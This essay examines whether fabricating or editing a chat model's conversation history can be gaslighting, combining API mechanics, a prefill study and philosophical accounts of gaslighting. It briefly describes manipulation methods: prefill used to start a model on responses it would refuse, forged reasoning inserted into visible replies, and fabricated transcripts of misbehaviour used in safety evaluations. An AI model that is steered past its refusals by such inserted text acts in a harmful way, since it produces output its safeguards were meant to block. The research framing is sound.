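# Can editing a conversational AI's history be gaslighting?

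## Edited chat histories and the origin of the word gaslighting

Gaslighting, in the everyday sense, is leading someone to distrust their own memory, perception or judgement without good grounds. The word comes from a thriller about a marriage, and philosophers now disagree about how much it covers. Almost all of their writing on it concerns people. Conversational AI is an unusual case because a chat model relies on a written record of what it said earlier, rather than remembering it as a person would, and whoever supplies that record can change it. Such a change might be gaslighting, only a form of deception, or neither, if there is nobody to deceive. Deciding which it is requires knowing how the record works and what the original story was about.

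### How a chat model gets its past

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation, so a conversation with one is a series of separate computations that a program joins together. Suppose a user asks an assistant for 17 × 24. The developer's program sends the model one message, labelled "user", and the model returns "408". When the user asks for half of that, the program sends a second request containing three messages: the original question labelled "user", the answer labelled "assistant", and the new question labelled "user". The model processes all three from the beginning and generates the next message. The program resends the whole conversation each time, so the fiftieth request contains ninety-nine messages.

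The transcript is the text of the conversation so far, and an assistant turn is any part of it labelled as the model's own words. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for the Claude models as it stood in December 2026, describes the interface as stateless by default, which means that the server keeps nothing between requests and the developer sends the full history each time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Its sample code sends the model a user's "knock knock", an assistant turn reading "Who's there?" and the user's "Orange". The developer, rather than a model, wrote "Who's there?", and the sample appears under a heading about constructing a past conversation by hand. Anthropic's documentation likewise tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude.

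Chatting with a model does not change its numerical weights, which are set in training. Two requests with identical contents therefore give the model the same past, whether the model or someone else wrote the assistant turns.

Some services now store the history on their own servers. OpenAI offers a stored conversation with a permanent identifier, and also lets developers chain each request to the previous response. Google's *Interactions API*, for the Gemini models, keeps the history unless the developer opts out. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, whose threads expire five minutes after the last request. This storage changes who holds the copy but does not give the model a second source to check it against, and OpenAI still charges for all the earlier text in a chain as input to each new request. Storage can make some tampering harder. One contributor to a developer-forum thread,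 *Responses API*, reports that developers can delete older messages from OpenAI's stored conversations but not from a chain of responses. A developer who wants full control can still send the whole history with each request.

### Three places to put words in a model's mouth

A fabricated turn is an assistant turn, or part of one, that the model did not produce. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) classifies such text by its position. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 is asked to choose between indie and blockbuster games and picks indie games. The researchers then supply text that favours blockbusters.

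The researchers insert text in one of three places. The first is a past turn. They write a complete earlier answer that commits the assistant to blockbusters, add a user message asking for one final answer, and let the model reply. The second is the start of the present reply. They write roughly the first 25 words, stop in mid-sentence, and let the model finish the sentence as its own. Developers call this a prefill, though Wang and colleagues use the word for all three kinds. The third is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which users often never see. The researchers supply reasoning that leans towards blockbusters and break it off before it reaches a conclusion.

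The companies treat these places very differently, and the rules changed during 2026.

Past assistant turns remain the most open to editing. OpenAI's sample code includes a hand-written assistant turn, and Anthropic permits such turns on its current models. Google labels these turns "model", while the other two companies use "assistant". Google's *Thought signatures* describes a way to add tool calls that Gemini never made, for instance when a developer transfers a conversation from another model. Google advises this only as a last resort because it worsens the model's performance.

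Anthropic, however, now checks for some edits. It introduced the check with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The developer receives Claude's hidden reasoning as an encrypted block and returns it with the next request. The server then verifies that nothing before the block has changed, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and every earlier message. If anything has changed, the request fails with an error. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other recent models, according to Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*.

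Developers can still edit histories under this rule. They can ask the server to discard the affected reasoning, and it will then accept the altered transcript. A conversation written from scratch has no reasoning blocks to check. Anthropic presents the rule mainly as a defence against distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs. Without the rule, a user could get Claude to print its encrypted reasoning by editing what came before a block. Anthropic does not list protecting Claude's view of its own past among its reasons.

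Anthropic is phasing out prefill. Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept it, but later models return an error. Anthropic has already retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platform and has marked Opus 4.5 for retirement. OpenAI's guide to conversation state doesn't mention prefill. Elsewhere, the practice was still common enough in 2026 for Wang and colleagues to find 22 models that supported their kinds of tampering through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. Anyone who runs an openly published model on their own machine assembles the entire input, so they can insert words anywhere in it.

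Hidden reasoning is the hardest of the three to forge. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the developer sees at most a summary written by a different model, and that the full text is returned in an encrypted signature, which the server uses to confirm that Claude generated it. If the block's readable field comes back empty, the server ignores any text a developer adds there. OpenAI and Google also return reasoning in encrypted form, and Google's Gemini 3 models reject requests that lack a required signature during tool use. Developers can therefore often omit old reasoning, but they cannot easily insert new reasoning. Wang and colleagues imitated hidden reasoning on closed models by starting the visible reply with a marker that opens a reasoning passage and writing false thoughts after it. This method needs prefill, so it no longer works on Anthropic's newer models.

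### Who edits histories, and why

The developer whose program talks to the model is best placed to edit the chat history. Someone using a finished chat product normally writes only the user's side, so they can lie to the assistant about what it said but cannot rewrite its turns.

Most editing is routine. Anthropic's developer guide on preserved thinking says that programs commonly add a reminder and delete it at the next request, or drop or summarise the oldest turns once a conversation grows too long. Anthropic's own servers will do the summarising on request, so a long-running assistant may be working from a summary of things it once said in full. Prefill has had equally routine uses. In Anthropic's example, the developer starts the reply to a multiple-choice question with "The answer is (" so that the model writes the letter next.

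Safety researchers also depend on fabricated turns. In one kind of test that Wang and colleagues describe, evaluators give a model a fabricated transcript in which it has already begun to misbehave and watch whether it continues. Editing or replacing a model's output is a standard tool in research on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely without trusting it. Attackers also use prefill, to start a model on a response it would otherwise refuse to give.

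Edits can also correct mistakes. If an assistant gets a sum wrong, a program can put the right figure into the old assistant turn, and the model will continue from that figure with no sign that it made a mistake. Technically, this is the same operation as replacing a right figure with a wrong one, so if some edits are gaslighting, it must be because of something more than the change to the text.

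### Gas Light

Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* dates from 1938, and George Cukor filmed it in 1944. An essay on gaslighting in the London Review of Books retells the film. Paula and Gregory are newlyweds in 1880s London, living in a house Paula inherited from her aunt. Gregory murdered the aunt for her jewels but couldn't find them, and he married Paula so he could keep looking. He wants Paula shut away in an asylum, so he tries to convince both her and others that she is losing her mind.

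He does so in two ways. He denies things that happened, as when Paula reads him a letter addressed to her aunt and he later insists that there never was a letter. He also manufactures evidence of things she never did. He slips his pocket watch into her handbag, remarks that it is missing, and then "finds" it there. He moves a painting and persuades her that she moved it. He gives her a brooch, the brooch disappears, and he forgives her for losing it. Paula protests at first that she did none of this, but after enough incidents she says, "I suppose I must have."

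Gregory dims the lamps of the title unintentionally. Each evening he pretends to go out but instead searches the attic, and when he lights the gas there, the lamps in the rest of the house dim. The dimming is the one thing Paula can be sure she is not imagining, and a detective eventually works out its cause. The story therefore contains independent evidence that Gregory had not thought to control.

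Psychoanalysts were writing about "the gaslight phenomenon" by the late 1960s. The word has since spread to politics and corporate public relations, where people still disagree about what it should cover.

When Gregory tells Paula there was no letter, she remembers reading it, and he mostly tries to make her stop relying on that memory. A chat model whose transcript has been changed has no stored memory of the exchange to compare with the new version. It may still detect the change from clues, such as a phrase it would not have used, but experiments are needed to show how often models do this.

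### Four versions of one sum

In each version of the arithmetic example below, a user asks for 17 × 24 and the assistant correctly answers 408. The versions differ in what happens next.

| Version | Assistant turn in the transcript | What the user writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 398, silently put in place of 408 | Nothing about it; the chat goes on |
| B | 398, silently put in place of 408 | "You said 398. You keep getting sums wrong." |
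| C | 408, as the model wrote it | A denial that the assistant ever said 408 |
| D | Many small changes over a long chat | Remarks, now and then, that the assistant is becoming unreliable |

In version A, the transcript gives the wrong product of 17 and 24 and misreports what the assistant said it was. The model can check the product by recalculating it (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408), but this doesn't show what the assistant originally said. If the model notices the error, it sees it attributed to itself, and a mistake of its own would explain the text at least as well as an edit by someone else.

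Claude's hidden reasoning could sometimes reveal an edit. As Anthropic describes its check, changing an answer invalidates the reasoning blocks that come after it, but the block that produced the answer comes before it. An editor who changed only the answer, from 408 to 398, could therefore leave Claude with hidden reasoning that arrives at 408 and a visible answer of 398. That mismatch would be a clue, like the dimming lamps. The clue may be missing, though, because Claude may skip the reasoning for such an easy question, and outside tool use the editor can generally leave the block out.

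Version B adds an accusation. Its first sentence matches the transcript but misreports what happened. Its second uses the altered figure as evidence against the assistant's competence in general, not just on this sum. Gregory does something similar with his watch when he plants it and then draws attention to where it turned up. None of the film's incidents, as the essay retells them, is a real counterpart to version A, because Gregory always makes sure that Paula hears about them.

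Version C needs no access to the transcript, so any user of any chat product can try it. It resembles the episode with the letter, except that here the evidence is still available. The model can reread its own turn and find 408 there, and only the user's word contradicts it.

Version D happens gradually, like Gregory's campaign. Someone changes a digit in one place, a date in another, and perhaps a name that the assistant had spelled correctly. Each change is small, and the user's remarks about the mistakes can be mild or even kind. But each new request sends the whole transcript again, so after forty exchanges the model's input contains a long series of mistakes labeled as its own, along with the user's patient remarks pointing them out.

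## What philosophers say gaslighting requires

Philosophers agree that Gregory gaslights Paula, but they disagree about which parts of his conduct make it gaslighting. He lies to her, fabricates evidence, plays on her affection and cuts her off from other people. The main accounts don't require all of this, which would exclude almost everything but the film, but they do require more than a false and unsettling remark, which is found in many ordinary quarrels. In most of these accounts, the gaslighter is "he" and the target is "she".

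### Standing as a knower

Much of the debate responds to Kate Abramson's *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting* (2014). Abramson thinks gaslighters cannot tolerate disagreement from certain people, usually those close to them. Even if a gaslighter won one argument, his target could always raise a new objection, so he attacks her ability to object at all. Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, quotes Abramson as saying that he wants his target to have "nowhere left to stand from which to disagree". He tries to destroy what Abramson calls the target's standing to issue challenges. More generally, this is her standing as a knower, which she has when her word and judgement count, so that she can disagree and expect an answer.

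Abramson's central example comes from the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*. Pat, a golfer, has narrowly lost a tournament, partly because her fiancé, Collier, was unsupportive. He suggests that she has worked long enough and that they should bring the wedding forward. She says she feels like a flop he is rescuing, and that she has to be in charge of herself. He asks what good that is. When she wants time to think it over, he tells her not to "think it under" and opens his newspaper. Collier treats it as settled that Pat can't run her own life, without giving any evidence, and lets her see that she may lose him if she disagrees.

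On Abramson's account, a gaslighter (i) aims to destroy the target's standing to challenge him, (ii) demands that she see things his way, including his view of her, and (iii) backs the demand with manipulative threats, which he may leave unspoken. In the paradigm case he does this constantly and wholeheartedly. Abramson reads "that's crazy" and "don't be paranoid" as orders, though they sound like claims about the world. She argues that Collier would not need threats if he only wanted Pat to take his word for something.

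This puts her at odds with philosophers who class gaslighting as an epistemic injustice. Miranda Fricker coined that term for a wrong done to someone specifically in her capacity as a knower. In testimonial injustice, one of its two main kinds, a hearer gives a speaker's word too little credit because of a prejudice about her social identity, as when a white juror discounts a Black witness. In the other, hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts that someone needs to make sense of her own experience. *Are you gaslighting me?* applies this idea to the word "gaslighting" itself, arguing that a person who has the concept may still suffer the effects but can at least name the practice as unjust.

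Abramson objects to comparing gaslighting with testimonial injustice. A juror who commits testimonial injustice assesses the witness's credibility and gets it wrong, while a gaslighter wants a situation in which there is "no credibility to be assessed". This is a fair contrast between their goals, but it doesn't show that evidence and credibility play no part in how the gaslighter achieves his. Most of Abramson's critics have started from this objection.

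A decade later, Abramson's *On Gaslighting* (2024) strengthened the aim. According to her publisher's summary, the gaslighter wants his target to see herself as incapable of forming appropriate beliefs and reactions, and also wants this to become true. In the first chapter, Abramson calls Gregory a caricature, because people who treat others this way mostly do not set out consciously to drive them mad. The aim therefore need not be a conscious plan, but it must belong to a person. Publishers Weekly's review reports that she rejects talk of "structural gaslighting", which attributes the same maddening effect to social structures, and thinks people have stretched the word "gaslighting" to cover mere dismissal, shaming and betrayal.

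### Trust in oneself and trust in another

Spear agrees with Abramson about the aim and adds that the gaslighter needs the target to change her view of herself. Killing her, drugging her or ruining her reputation would also end her objections, but would not make her agree with the gaslighter.

Spear disagrees with Abramson about evidence and credibility. He points out that Gregory gives Paula reasons to believe him. She trusts his judgment of how things are, and he manufactures plausible evidence that her memory is failing. Spear sees no reason not to call this gaslighting, even if Gregory had never made a threat. He also thinks blunt assertion raises questions of credibility, because telling someone she has misread a situation implies that you read it better.

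His best argument starts from Abramson's claim that threats supply the target's motive for assent. The gaslighter wants the target to believe that she can't trust her own judgement, but a threat by itself changes only what she does. If Pat took Collier's manner as a sign that he, rather than she, had failed to grasp the situation, he might still get her to give up golf, but he wouldn't have changed her opinion of herself. She would still have a standpoint from which to disagree, which Abramson says the gaslighter wants to remove. Threats may help him by clouding her assessment of his credibility, but they can't replace that assessment.

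Spear's own account has four parts:

- The gaslighter attempts to undermine the target's self-trust.
- He does so to gain or keep control of her, by getting her to accept a picture of herself that neutralises her criticism and secures her consent.
- He works by manipulation, fabrication and deception.
- He relies on her trust in him as a peer or an authority.

Self-trust is the default reliance on one's own perception, memory and reasoning as generally sound. Spear, following the epistemologist Linda Zagzebski, holds that people are entitled to it without a special argument. They couldn't have one, because any proof that their faculties are reliable would have to use those faculties. But a person can lose the entitlement. Someone whose memories regularly contradicted each other would have reason to stop relying on them.

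Philosophers call a reason that removes the justification for a belief a defeater, and they distinguish two kinds. Suppose a man believes that the French Revolution began in 1778. If a respected historian tells him it began in 1789, he has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think his belief is probably false. If he learns instead that the website where he read the date is full of errors, he has an undercutting defeater, which leaves him with no reason to think the date is right or wrong. Being told that his memory is failing would also give him an undercutting defeater, but the unreliable source would be himself.

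The target's position also resembles a puzzle about disagreement. Two people are epistemic peers if they are about equally well informed, able and free from bias. When peers divide a restaurant bill and reach different totals, some philosophers ("conciliationists") say that each should become less confident, and others ("steadfast" theorists) say that each may keep their original view. In gaslighting, the disagreement is about whether the target can judge at all. She can't use her own judgement to settle this without assuming that it works, which is the point in dispute. She also can't go on trusting both herself and the gaslighter, because either her faculties are failing or he isn't the honest and competent man she takes him to be.

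Sometimes a person should believe someone who tells her that her judgement is failing. A close friend may notice that she has been misremembering things, or doctors may diagnose early Alzheimer's disease and family members may supply examples that support the diagnosis. Spear thinks it would be arrogant to ignore such evidence, and that gaslighters mimic this situation. He even allows that a skilful enough gaslighter could leave his victim with evidence that, by her own standards, should lead her to accept that her judgement has failed. This affects how to read the everyday definition, in which the target comes to distrust herself "without good grounds". Paula reasons quite well from the watch that turns up in her handbag, but her grounds are bad because Gregory planted it there.

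According to Spear, a victim of gaslighting should give up her general self-trust only in response to evidence, not out of fear of a quarrel or love for the gaslighter. To decide that saving a marriage is worth the sacrifice, she has to trust her own judgement of what matters, which is part of what she would be giving up. Deferring to others on particular matters is harmless by comparison, and people rightly defer to those with sharper eyes or better mathematics. Spear also draws on Robert Pasnau, who argues that self-trust is valuable in itself, so a person may keep her view despite some contrary evidence.

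This implies, uncomfortably, that some victims are partly responsible for giving in. Spear accepts this for victims who had sufficient reason to keep trusting themselves and were psychologically able to act on it. He thinks cases where one of these conditions isn't met are probably common, and that a victim's share of responsibility never reduces the gaslighter's. He doesn't resolve a harder problem, which is that someone who concludes that her judgement is untrustworthy has used that judgement to reach the conclusion.

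### Disbelief and manipulation

Abramson and Spear might disagree partly because they use "gaslighting" to mean two different things. Stark (2019), in *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, distinguishes manipulative gaslighting from epistemic gaslighting, which she considers a form of testimonial injustice.

Her example of the epistemic kind comes from work by Rachel McKinnon. A man repeatedly uses the wrong pronouns for Victoria, a trans woman, at a department event. Victoria tells her colleague Susan, who thinks of trans women as overly emotional. Susan replies that the man would never do that and that Victoria must have misheard because she is primed to hear it everywhere. Susan wrongs Victoria by giving her too little credit because of a stereotype. She isn't trying to achieve anything by this, and it is wrong whether or not it affects Victoria's confidence.

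Stark illustrates manipulative gaslighting with a case from the therapist Robin Stern. Norm is always late, and his friend Robin tells him that this is disrespectful. He vehemently denies it and says she is too sensitive. When the argument recurs, he escalates: "You really have a problem with time, don't you?" Eventually Robin wonders whether she is being inflexible. The main wrong is the manipulation, which makes her lose confidence in herself both as a knower and as a moral equal. Norm needs leverage, which he has because Robin cares what he thinks, but he needn't belong to a more powerful group. Manipulation always has an aim, although Stark, like Abramson, holds that the manipulator may be unaware of it.

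Stark's definition of manipulative gaslighting has a feature that Abramson's and Spear's lack, in that it depends on who has the better case. All of the following must hold:

- The evidence can support the target's judgement, whether or not her own reasons for it are good ones.
- The evidence does not support the gaslighter's contrary judgement.
- He sidesteps the evidence, for instance by ridiculing her, changing the subject or turning the accusation round.
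- He displaces the issue, which means that he explains her judgement by some defect in her instead of answering it.

These conditions separate gaslighting from honest disagreement. If Robin complained that Norm's loafers were disrespectful, he could deny it without gaslighting her, because no evidence would support her. Or suppose a bug in Norm's calendar records their meetings later than the time they agreed on. He is late but has good reason to think he isn't, so he isn't gaslighting her when he denies it.

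The calendar also creates the most awkward case for Stark. In this case, Norm has his faulty calendar, mentions it, meets with scepticism, and then tells Robin that she is accusing him because she is neurotic and full of anger towards men. This looks a lot like gaslighting. Stark answers that Norm isn't manipulating Robin, because he has given her what he justifiably believes to be a good reason, though his behaviour is still objectionable and may count as epistemic gaslighting if he disbelieves her because she is a woman. The reply is consistent, but it means that two people could say the same insulting words to Robin, with the same effect on her, and only the one without the calendar would be gaslighting her.

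Stark goes further than Abramson in treating gaslighting as something groups do. In one of her examples, a television reporter laments the ruined prospects of two young men convicted of rape, and every woman watching may begin to doubt her sense of what counts as a serious wrong. Few people who talk this way think they are manipulating anyone, but Stark thinks that together they discourage women from accusing men and make it easier for men to harm women. She counts the resulting self-doubt as a form of psychological oppression. Her view is close to the structural notion of gaslighting that Abramson rejects, though each of Stark's examples has an identifiable speaker.

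### Domination by consent

*Normative Isolation* (Bagnoli 2023) defines gaslighting as a form of domination that succeeds when the victim acquiesces in it because she has lost her self-respect, meaning her awareness that she is entitled to make claims on others as their equal. Bagnoli thinks this loss is more fundamental than a loss of credibility or self-trust. A person can lose confidence and keep her self-respect. Someone who doubts her memory because of good contrary evidence still expects others to hear her out, and Bagnoli regards such doubts as a normal part of reasoning with other people. Paula, however, no longer expects to be heard at all by the end, and treats Gregory as the only person whose claims count.

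Bagnoli compares gaslighting with coercion. A mugger gives his victim a reason to hand over her wallet, but she may remain sure that he has no right to it, whereas a victim of gaslighting submits for reasons she accepts. The gaslighter draws her into what looks like an ordinary exchange of evidence and uses it to persuade her that she isn't fit to take part, even though such an exchange only makes sense between people who can respond to reasons. He then offers to take over her decisions, and the offer looks like protection.

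The gaslighter also needs to keep other people away from his victim or win them over, since a sceptical outsider might lead her to doubt him. Gregory humiliates Paula in front of friends, and she takes the housemaid's hostility as confirmation of what he says. Bagnoli treats this isolation as part of what gaslighting is, rather than just a helpful technique. She therefore requires an aim of domination, a distorted exchange of reasons, isolation, and the victim's acquiescence, all building up over time within a personal relationship. The gaslighter may deceive himself about his aim and sincerely believe he is looking after the victim.

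Her second example is Stephen Frears's film *Philomena* (2013). Philomena, a Catholic girl, becomes pregnant and goes into a convent, where the nuns treat the pregnancy as proof that her moral capacities are defective. They blame and shame her until she believes she is unfit to be a mother, and she gives up her son for adoption. The other women in the convent have stopped resisting, which makes resistance look pointless. Many years later, a journalist who helps her search for her son doubts that her forgiveness of the nuns is her own judgement. Bagnoli doesn't count this as gaslighting, because the journalist genuinely disagrees with Philomena about morality. But she notes that even well-meaning helpers tend to second-guess people who have been gaslit.

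Bagnoli argues that gaslighting damages other parts of self-respect besides respect for oneself as a knower, because Gregory wants to subjugate Paula in every part of her life. That motive is plausible for Gregory but less so for Norm, who mainly wants to be in the right about his timekeeping.

The requirement that the victim acquiesce is harder to defend. If acquiescence is necessary, as Bagnoli says at one point, then a woman who saw through all of Gregory's tricks would have been targeted but not gaslighted. Stark identifies gaslighting with the behaviour, whether or not it succeeds, and Spear defines it as an attempt, though he sometimes uses the word for the result. English allows "gaslight" to imply success, as "persuade" does, or only an attempt, as "argue with" does. When the target doesn't acquiesce, only the second use counts the behaviour as gaslighting.

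### Gaslighting without meaning to

Abramson, Spear, Stark (for the manipulative kind) and Bagnoli all hold that a gaslighter has an aim, conscious or not. Podosky's *Gaslighting, First- and Second-Order* (2021) focuses instead on the speaker's words. A speaker gaslights a hearer by using words that are apt to make her doubt her ability to interpret the world, whether or not she ends up doubting it. Podosky distinguishes disputes over whether a shared concept applies from disputes over which concept to use. Suppose a woman says a colleague has harassed her. Someone who answers that she must have misunderstood a friendly remark is disputing whether the concept applies. Someone who answers that harassment is a silly word for office banter is attacking the concept itself, and may thereby make her doubt her judgement. People often attack a concept in this way with no ill intent.

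Defining gaslighting only as behavior apt to make someone doubt her ability to interpret the world accounts for failed attempts, but it is too broad. It would also include a doctor honestly telling a patient that she has dementia.

In *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, Kirk-Giannini shares Podosky's doubts about intention and tries to state exactly what separates the gaslighter from the doctor. He begins with the wife in Hamilton's play, whose husband tells her the lamps aren't dimming. If she believes him, she must conclude that something is badly wrong with the way she forms beliefs. If she doesn't, she must conclude that he is untrustworthy, which will probably end the marriage. Kirk-Giannini takes this dilemma and the harm that follows if she trusts him to be the marks of gaslighting.

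His full definition, published in 2023, says that one person (A) gaslights another (B) with respect to a proposition *p* if and only if four clauses hold:

1. A intentionally communicates *p* to B.
2. B knows that, if *p* is true, she has good reason to think she lacks basic epistemic competence in some domain D. A is in a position to know this as well.
3. A does not believe *p* both correctly and with the degree of justification that knowledge requires. The same goes for the belief that B lacks basic competence in D.
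4. B gives significant weight to A's testimony.

"Epistemic competence" means the ability to form beliefs well, and basic examples include seeing colours and remembering breakfast. One of Kirk-Giannini's cases shows how the clauses work. B is looking at a large yellow vase in perfect conditions, and A tries to convince her that it is blue. A has communicated a proposition (clause 1). If the vase really were blue, B's colour vision would be failing, and both of them can recognise this (clause 2). The vase is yellow, so A's belief, if he has it, isn't correct (clause 3). If B takes A's word seriously (clause 4), he is gaslighting her.

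Clause 3 rules out calling the doctor a gaslighter, because she knows that what she says is true. A sincere speaker can still meet the clause, though. If A doesn't know he is wearing coloured glasses that make the vase look blue to him, his belief is reasonable but false, and he meets the clause. Stark would excuse him because his evidence supports what he says.

The only intention these clauses require is the intention to say something. Kirk-Giannini defends this with a case that Abramson had already described as gaslighting. A graduate student tells her fellow students that she feels ostracised because of her gender. They ask for examples, then explain how she has misinterpreted or overreacted to each one. We aren't told what they intend, and he argues that the case would still be gaslighting if they were being contrary for fun. In practice, if gaslighting requires manipulation, nobody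 can confidently identify a case without first working out someone's motives.

Bagnoli answers this in her criticism of McKinnon's view that gaslighting is often unintentional. If every listener who wrongly doubts a speaker is gaslighting, she says, then gaslighting becomes indistinguishable from implicit bias and ordinary prejudice. Kirk-Giannini's clauses are narrower, since they require that the listener's words threaten the speaker's competence and that the speaker take them seriously. Still, Kirk-Giannini wants the concept to describe a predicament that a person can recognise from the inside, whereas Bagnoli wants it to describe something that one person does to another and deserves blame for.

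The word "basic" in clauses 2 and 3 was meant to exclude everyday disagreement. A palaeontologist who tells another that her theory of how the dinosaurs died out is implausible isn't gaslighting her, according to Kirk-Giannini because palaeontology isn't a basic competence. *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* (Hill 2024) gives a counterexample that changes the graduate student's story. The student now relies partly on complicated statistics to judge her experiences. Her peers know that she is right, but they tell her that women have every basic competence and lack certain advanced ones that only men possess, so she can't follow the statistics. She begins to wonder whether they have a point. Hill considers this a clear case of gaslighting, although the peers don't question her basic competence.

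Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, accepts the verdict and deletes "basic" from both clauses. He now thinks the definition excludes the palaeontologists without it. Clause 2 requires that *p*, if true, would be good evidence that B lacks competence, and he calls a proposition that meets this requirement a strong challenge. Competent palaeontologists often hold mistaken theories, so being wrong about the dinosaurs is poor evidence of incompetence. Likewise, one slip in a difficult pen-and-paper calculation doesn't show that a person can't do arithmetic. But "Women can't do advanced statistics" is a strong challenge to Hill's Paula, because it entails that she can't. He thinks that if her peers had said only that she must have gone wrong somewhere on this occasion, they would have been talking bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than gaslighting her.

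The revision also explains why the clearest examples concern sight and memory. People with normal colour vision almost never mistake yellow for blue in good light, so a single mistake of that kind would be serious evidence of a defect, unlike a single mistake in physics. How much a remark threatens someone therefore depends on how often competent people make mistakes at the same task. Kirk-Giannini has not yet said in general when a challenge is strong, so the revised definition leaves many intermediate cases undecided.

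Hill's story is also a problem for Abramson, who likewise describes the gaslighter's accusations as being about the target's basic rational competence. But the story isn't evidence against requiring that a gaslighter have an aim. The peers in the story know that Paula is right and lie to her about what she can do, so a philosopher who thinks gaslighting requires manipulation can count them as gaslighters.

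### The conditions compared

The table compares the accounts. "Not stated" means that the definition doesn't include the condition, though the author may or may not accept it. The row for Kirk-Giannini gives the 2025 version.

| Account | Intention | Communicated claim | Trust in the gaslighter | Prior self-trust | Success | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramson | Aim of destroying her standing, conscious or not | A demand, backed by threats | Typical; gives him leverage | Presupposed, as a standpoint to destroy | Not needed | Constant in the paradigm case |
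| Spear | Aim of controlling her through her view of herself | At least a tacit claim to see better than she does | Required | Required, though it may be fragile | Not needed; an attempt is enough | Usual; an ongoing project |
| Stark, epistemic | None, by definition | Disbelief in her report of a harm | Not stated; he has more social power | Not stated | Not needed | Not needed |
| Stark, manipulative | An aim, possibly unconscious | A denial, with a defect in her to explain her view | She must care what he thinks | Not stated; she needs a justifiable judgement | Not needed | Not stated |
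| Podosky | None | Words apt to cause doubt | Not stated | Not stated | Not needed | Not stated |
| Bagnoli | Aim of domination, possibly self-deceived | Reasons and faked evidence addressed to her | A personal bond of dependence | Self-respect, which she loses | Her acquiescence | Required; the wrong is cumulative |
| Kirk-Giannini | Only to communicate *p* | Required; must be a strong challenge to her competence | She gives his word significant weight | Not stated | Not needed | Not needed; once can be enough |

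## The case that a fabricated history can gaslight an AI

A fabricated turn is a false record of what an assistant said, so the best precedents for calling it gaslighting are cases in which someone uses a false record to mislead a person about her own past. *Gas Light* contains several, such as the watch that Gregory plants in Paula's handbag. Spear notes that Paula doesn't remember hiding or moving anything, which only seems to confirm that her memory is failing. She can't use her memory to detect the deception, because Gregory has already given her an explanation for why it is blank.

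### Faked videos of one's own past

Deepfakes are recordings that digitally map one person's face or voice onto someone else's body. They usually involve a maker, a person depicted and an audience. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) ask what happens when the person depicted is also the audience.

In their example, three friends compete for one another's attention. One tells another that she once said terrible things about the third. The accused friend doesn't remember this and is fairly sure she never would have done it. Her accuser then plays a video, apparently from about a year ago, that shows her slightly drunk in their favourite pub, saying those things. If she has never heard of deepfakes, she will find it hard to doubt the video. Even if she suspects a trick, she can't be certain, because hardly anyone remembers every pub conversation from a year ago.

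Rini and Cohen cite three experiments in which people went along with doctored images. In one, people chose their favourite brands and posed for photographs with them. The experimenters later showed them edited photographs with different brands, and many said without hesitation that those were their favourites. In another, people who saw faked photographs of themselves with broken pencils or unsealed envelopes were more likely to falsely remember being responsible. In the third, people who saw faked video of themselves cheating at a gambling game signed false confessions, and many came up with plausible reasons why they might have cheated. The brand experiment has nearly the same design as Wang and colleagues' test with indie and blockbuster games.

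These experiments show people accepting particular falsehoods about themselves, but Rini and Cohen most fear what they call panoptic gaslighting, in which someone loses faith in her memory altogether. They imagine a campaign of slightly altered Facebook videos, each showing the victim at last night's party or last week's dinner, doing something a little different from what she remembers. No single change would alarm her, but after enough of them she might stop trusting her memory.

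Rini and Cohen argue that panoptic gaslighting would damage the victim's self as well as her beliefs. On some prominent theories of personal identity, a person remains the same person over time because she can accurately recall her earlier experiences. A victim loses this connection if she doubts all her memories, and she acquires a past she never had if she starts to remember the faked events. On self-respect, Rini and Cohen quote the philosopher Trudy Govier, who argues that people need to trust their own memory, judgement and conscience to tell apt criticism from ill-founded criticism. Someone who can't do this becomes too easily swayed to keep seeing herself as a person in her own right. Finally, they draw on Bernard Williams, who denied that people start with clear beliefs and then report them. In his view, people's shifting moods and impulses settle into beliefs partly because they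 declare them to others, who then rely on what they said. This dependence is normally mutual, but a victim of panoptic gaslighting depends on someone who doesn't depend on her.

Rini and Cohen present this as the most speculative of the harms they discuss, and some parts of the argument apply to a chat model better than others. The claim about identity applies badly, because a model that never recalled its earlier replies can't lose the ability to recall them. Govier's point applies more easily, since a system that can't recognise ill-founded criticism will give way to any critic. Williams's point may fit best. An assistant's earlier turns are declarations that users rely on, and the assistant is supposed to stay consistent with them, but an editor can rewrite them at any time.

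Rini and Cohen also worry that deepfakes let jilted lovers and bored teenagers make convincing fabrications. Editing a transcript is even easier, because it only requires typing a different number.

### Interfering with someone's story or her words

People can also become unsure of their past when someone interferes with how they tell it. They mostly tell stories about themselves in conversation, where listeners help shape the story by asking questions, adding details and correcting mistakes. In narrative gaslighting, a listener maliciously uses this role to undermine the speaker's ability to tell her own story. The gaslighter may attack her memory of the events, her understanding of how they fit together, or her grasp of a concept she uses to describe them, such as assault. One woman told a sociologist that her boyfriend had interrupted her while she was reporting an assault to the police,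 asking with fake concern whether she was blanking out.

Telling someone she said something she didn't say would be an attack on her memory, since a past conversation is an event that both people took part in. But narrative gaslighting takes place in open conversation and involves a deliberate attempt to undermine the speaker. It could therefore cover the user's remarks in versions B, C and D of the arithmetic example, but not a silent edit, because a silent editor writes part of the assistant's story rather than disputing it.

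*Communicative Gaslighting* (McDonald, 2024) treats gaslighting as intentional misrepresentation that functions to undermine the target's trust in her ability to perceive, remember or reason. In communicative gaslighting, the gaslighter misrepresents an utterance in a way that undermines the target's trust in her ability to use and interpret language. The utterance can be his own. In Nabokov's *Lolita*, Charlotte finds the diary in which Humbert describes his desire for her daughter, and he tells her that she is hallucinating and that it is a draft of a novel. The utterance can also be the target's. For example, a woman asserts that something is sexist, and a man who understands her treats it as an expression of frustration, which leaves her wondering whether she put it badly.

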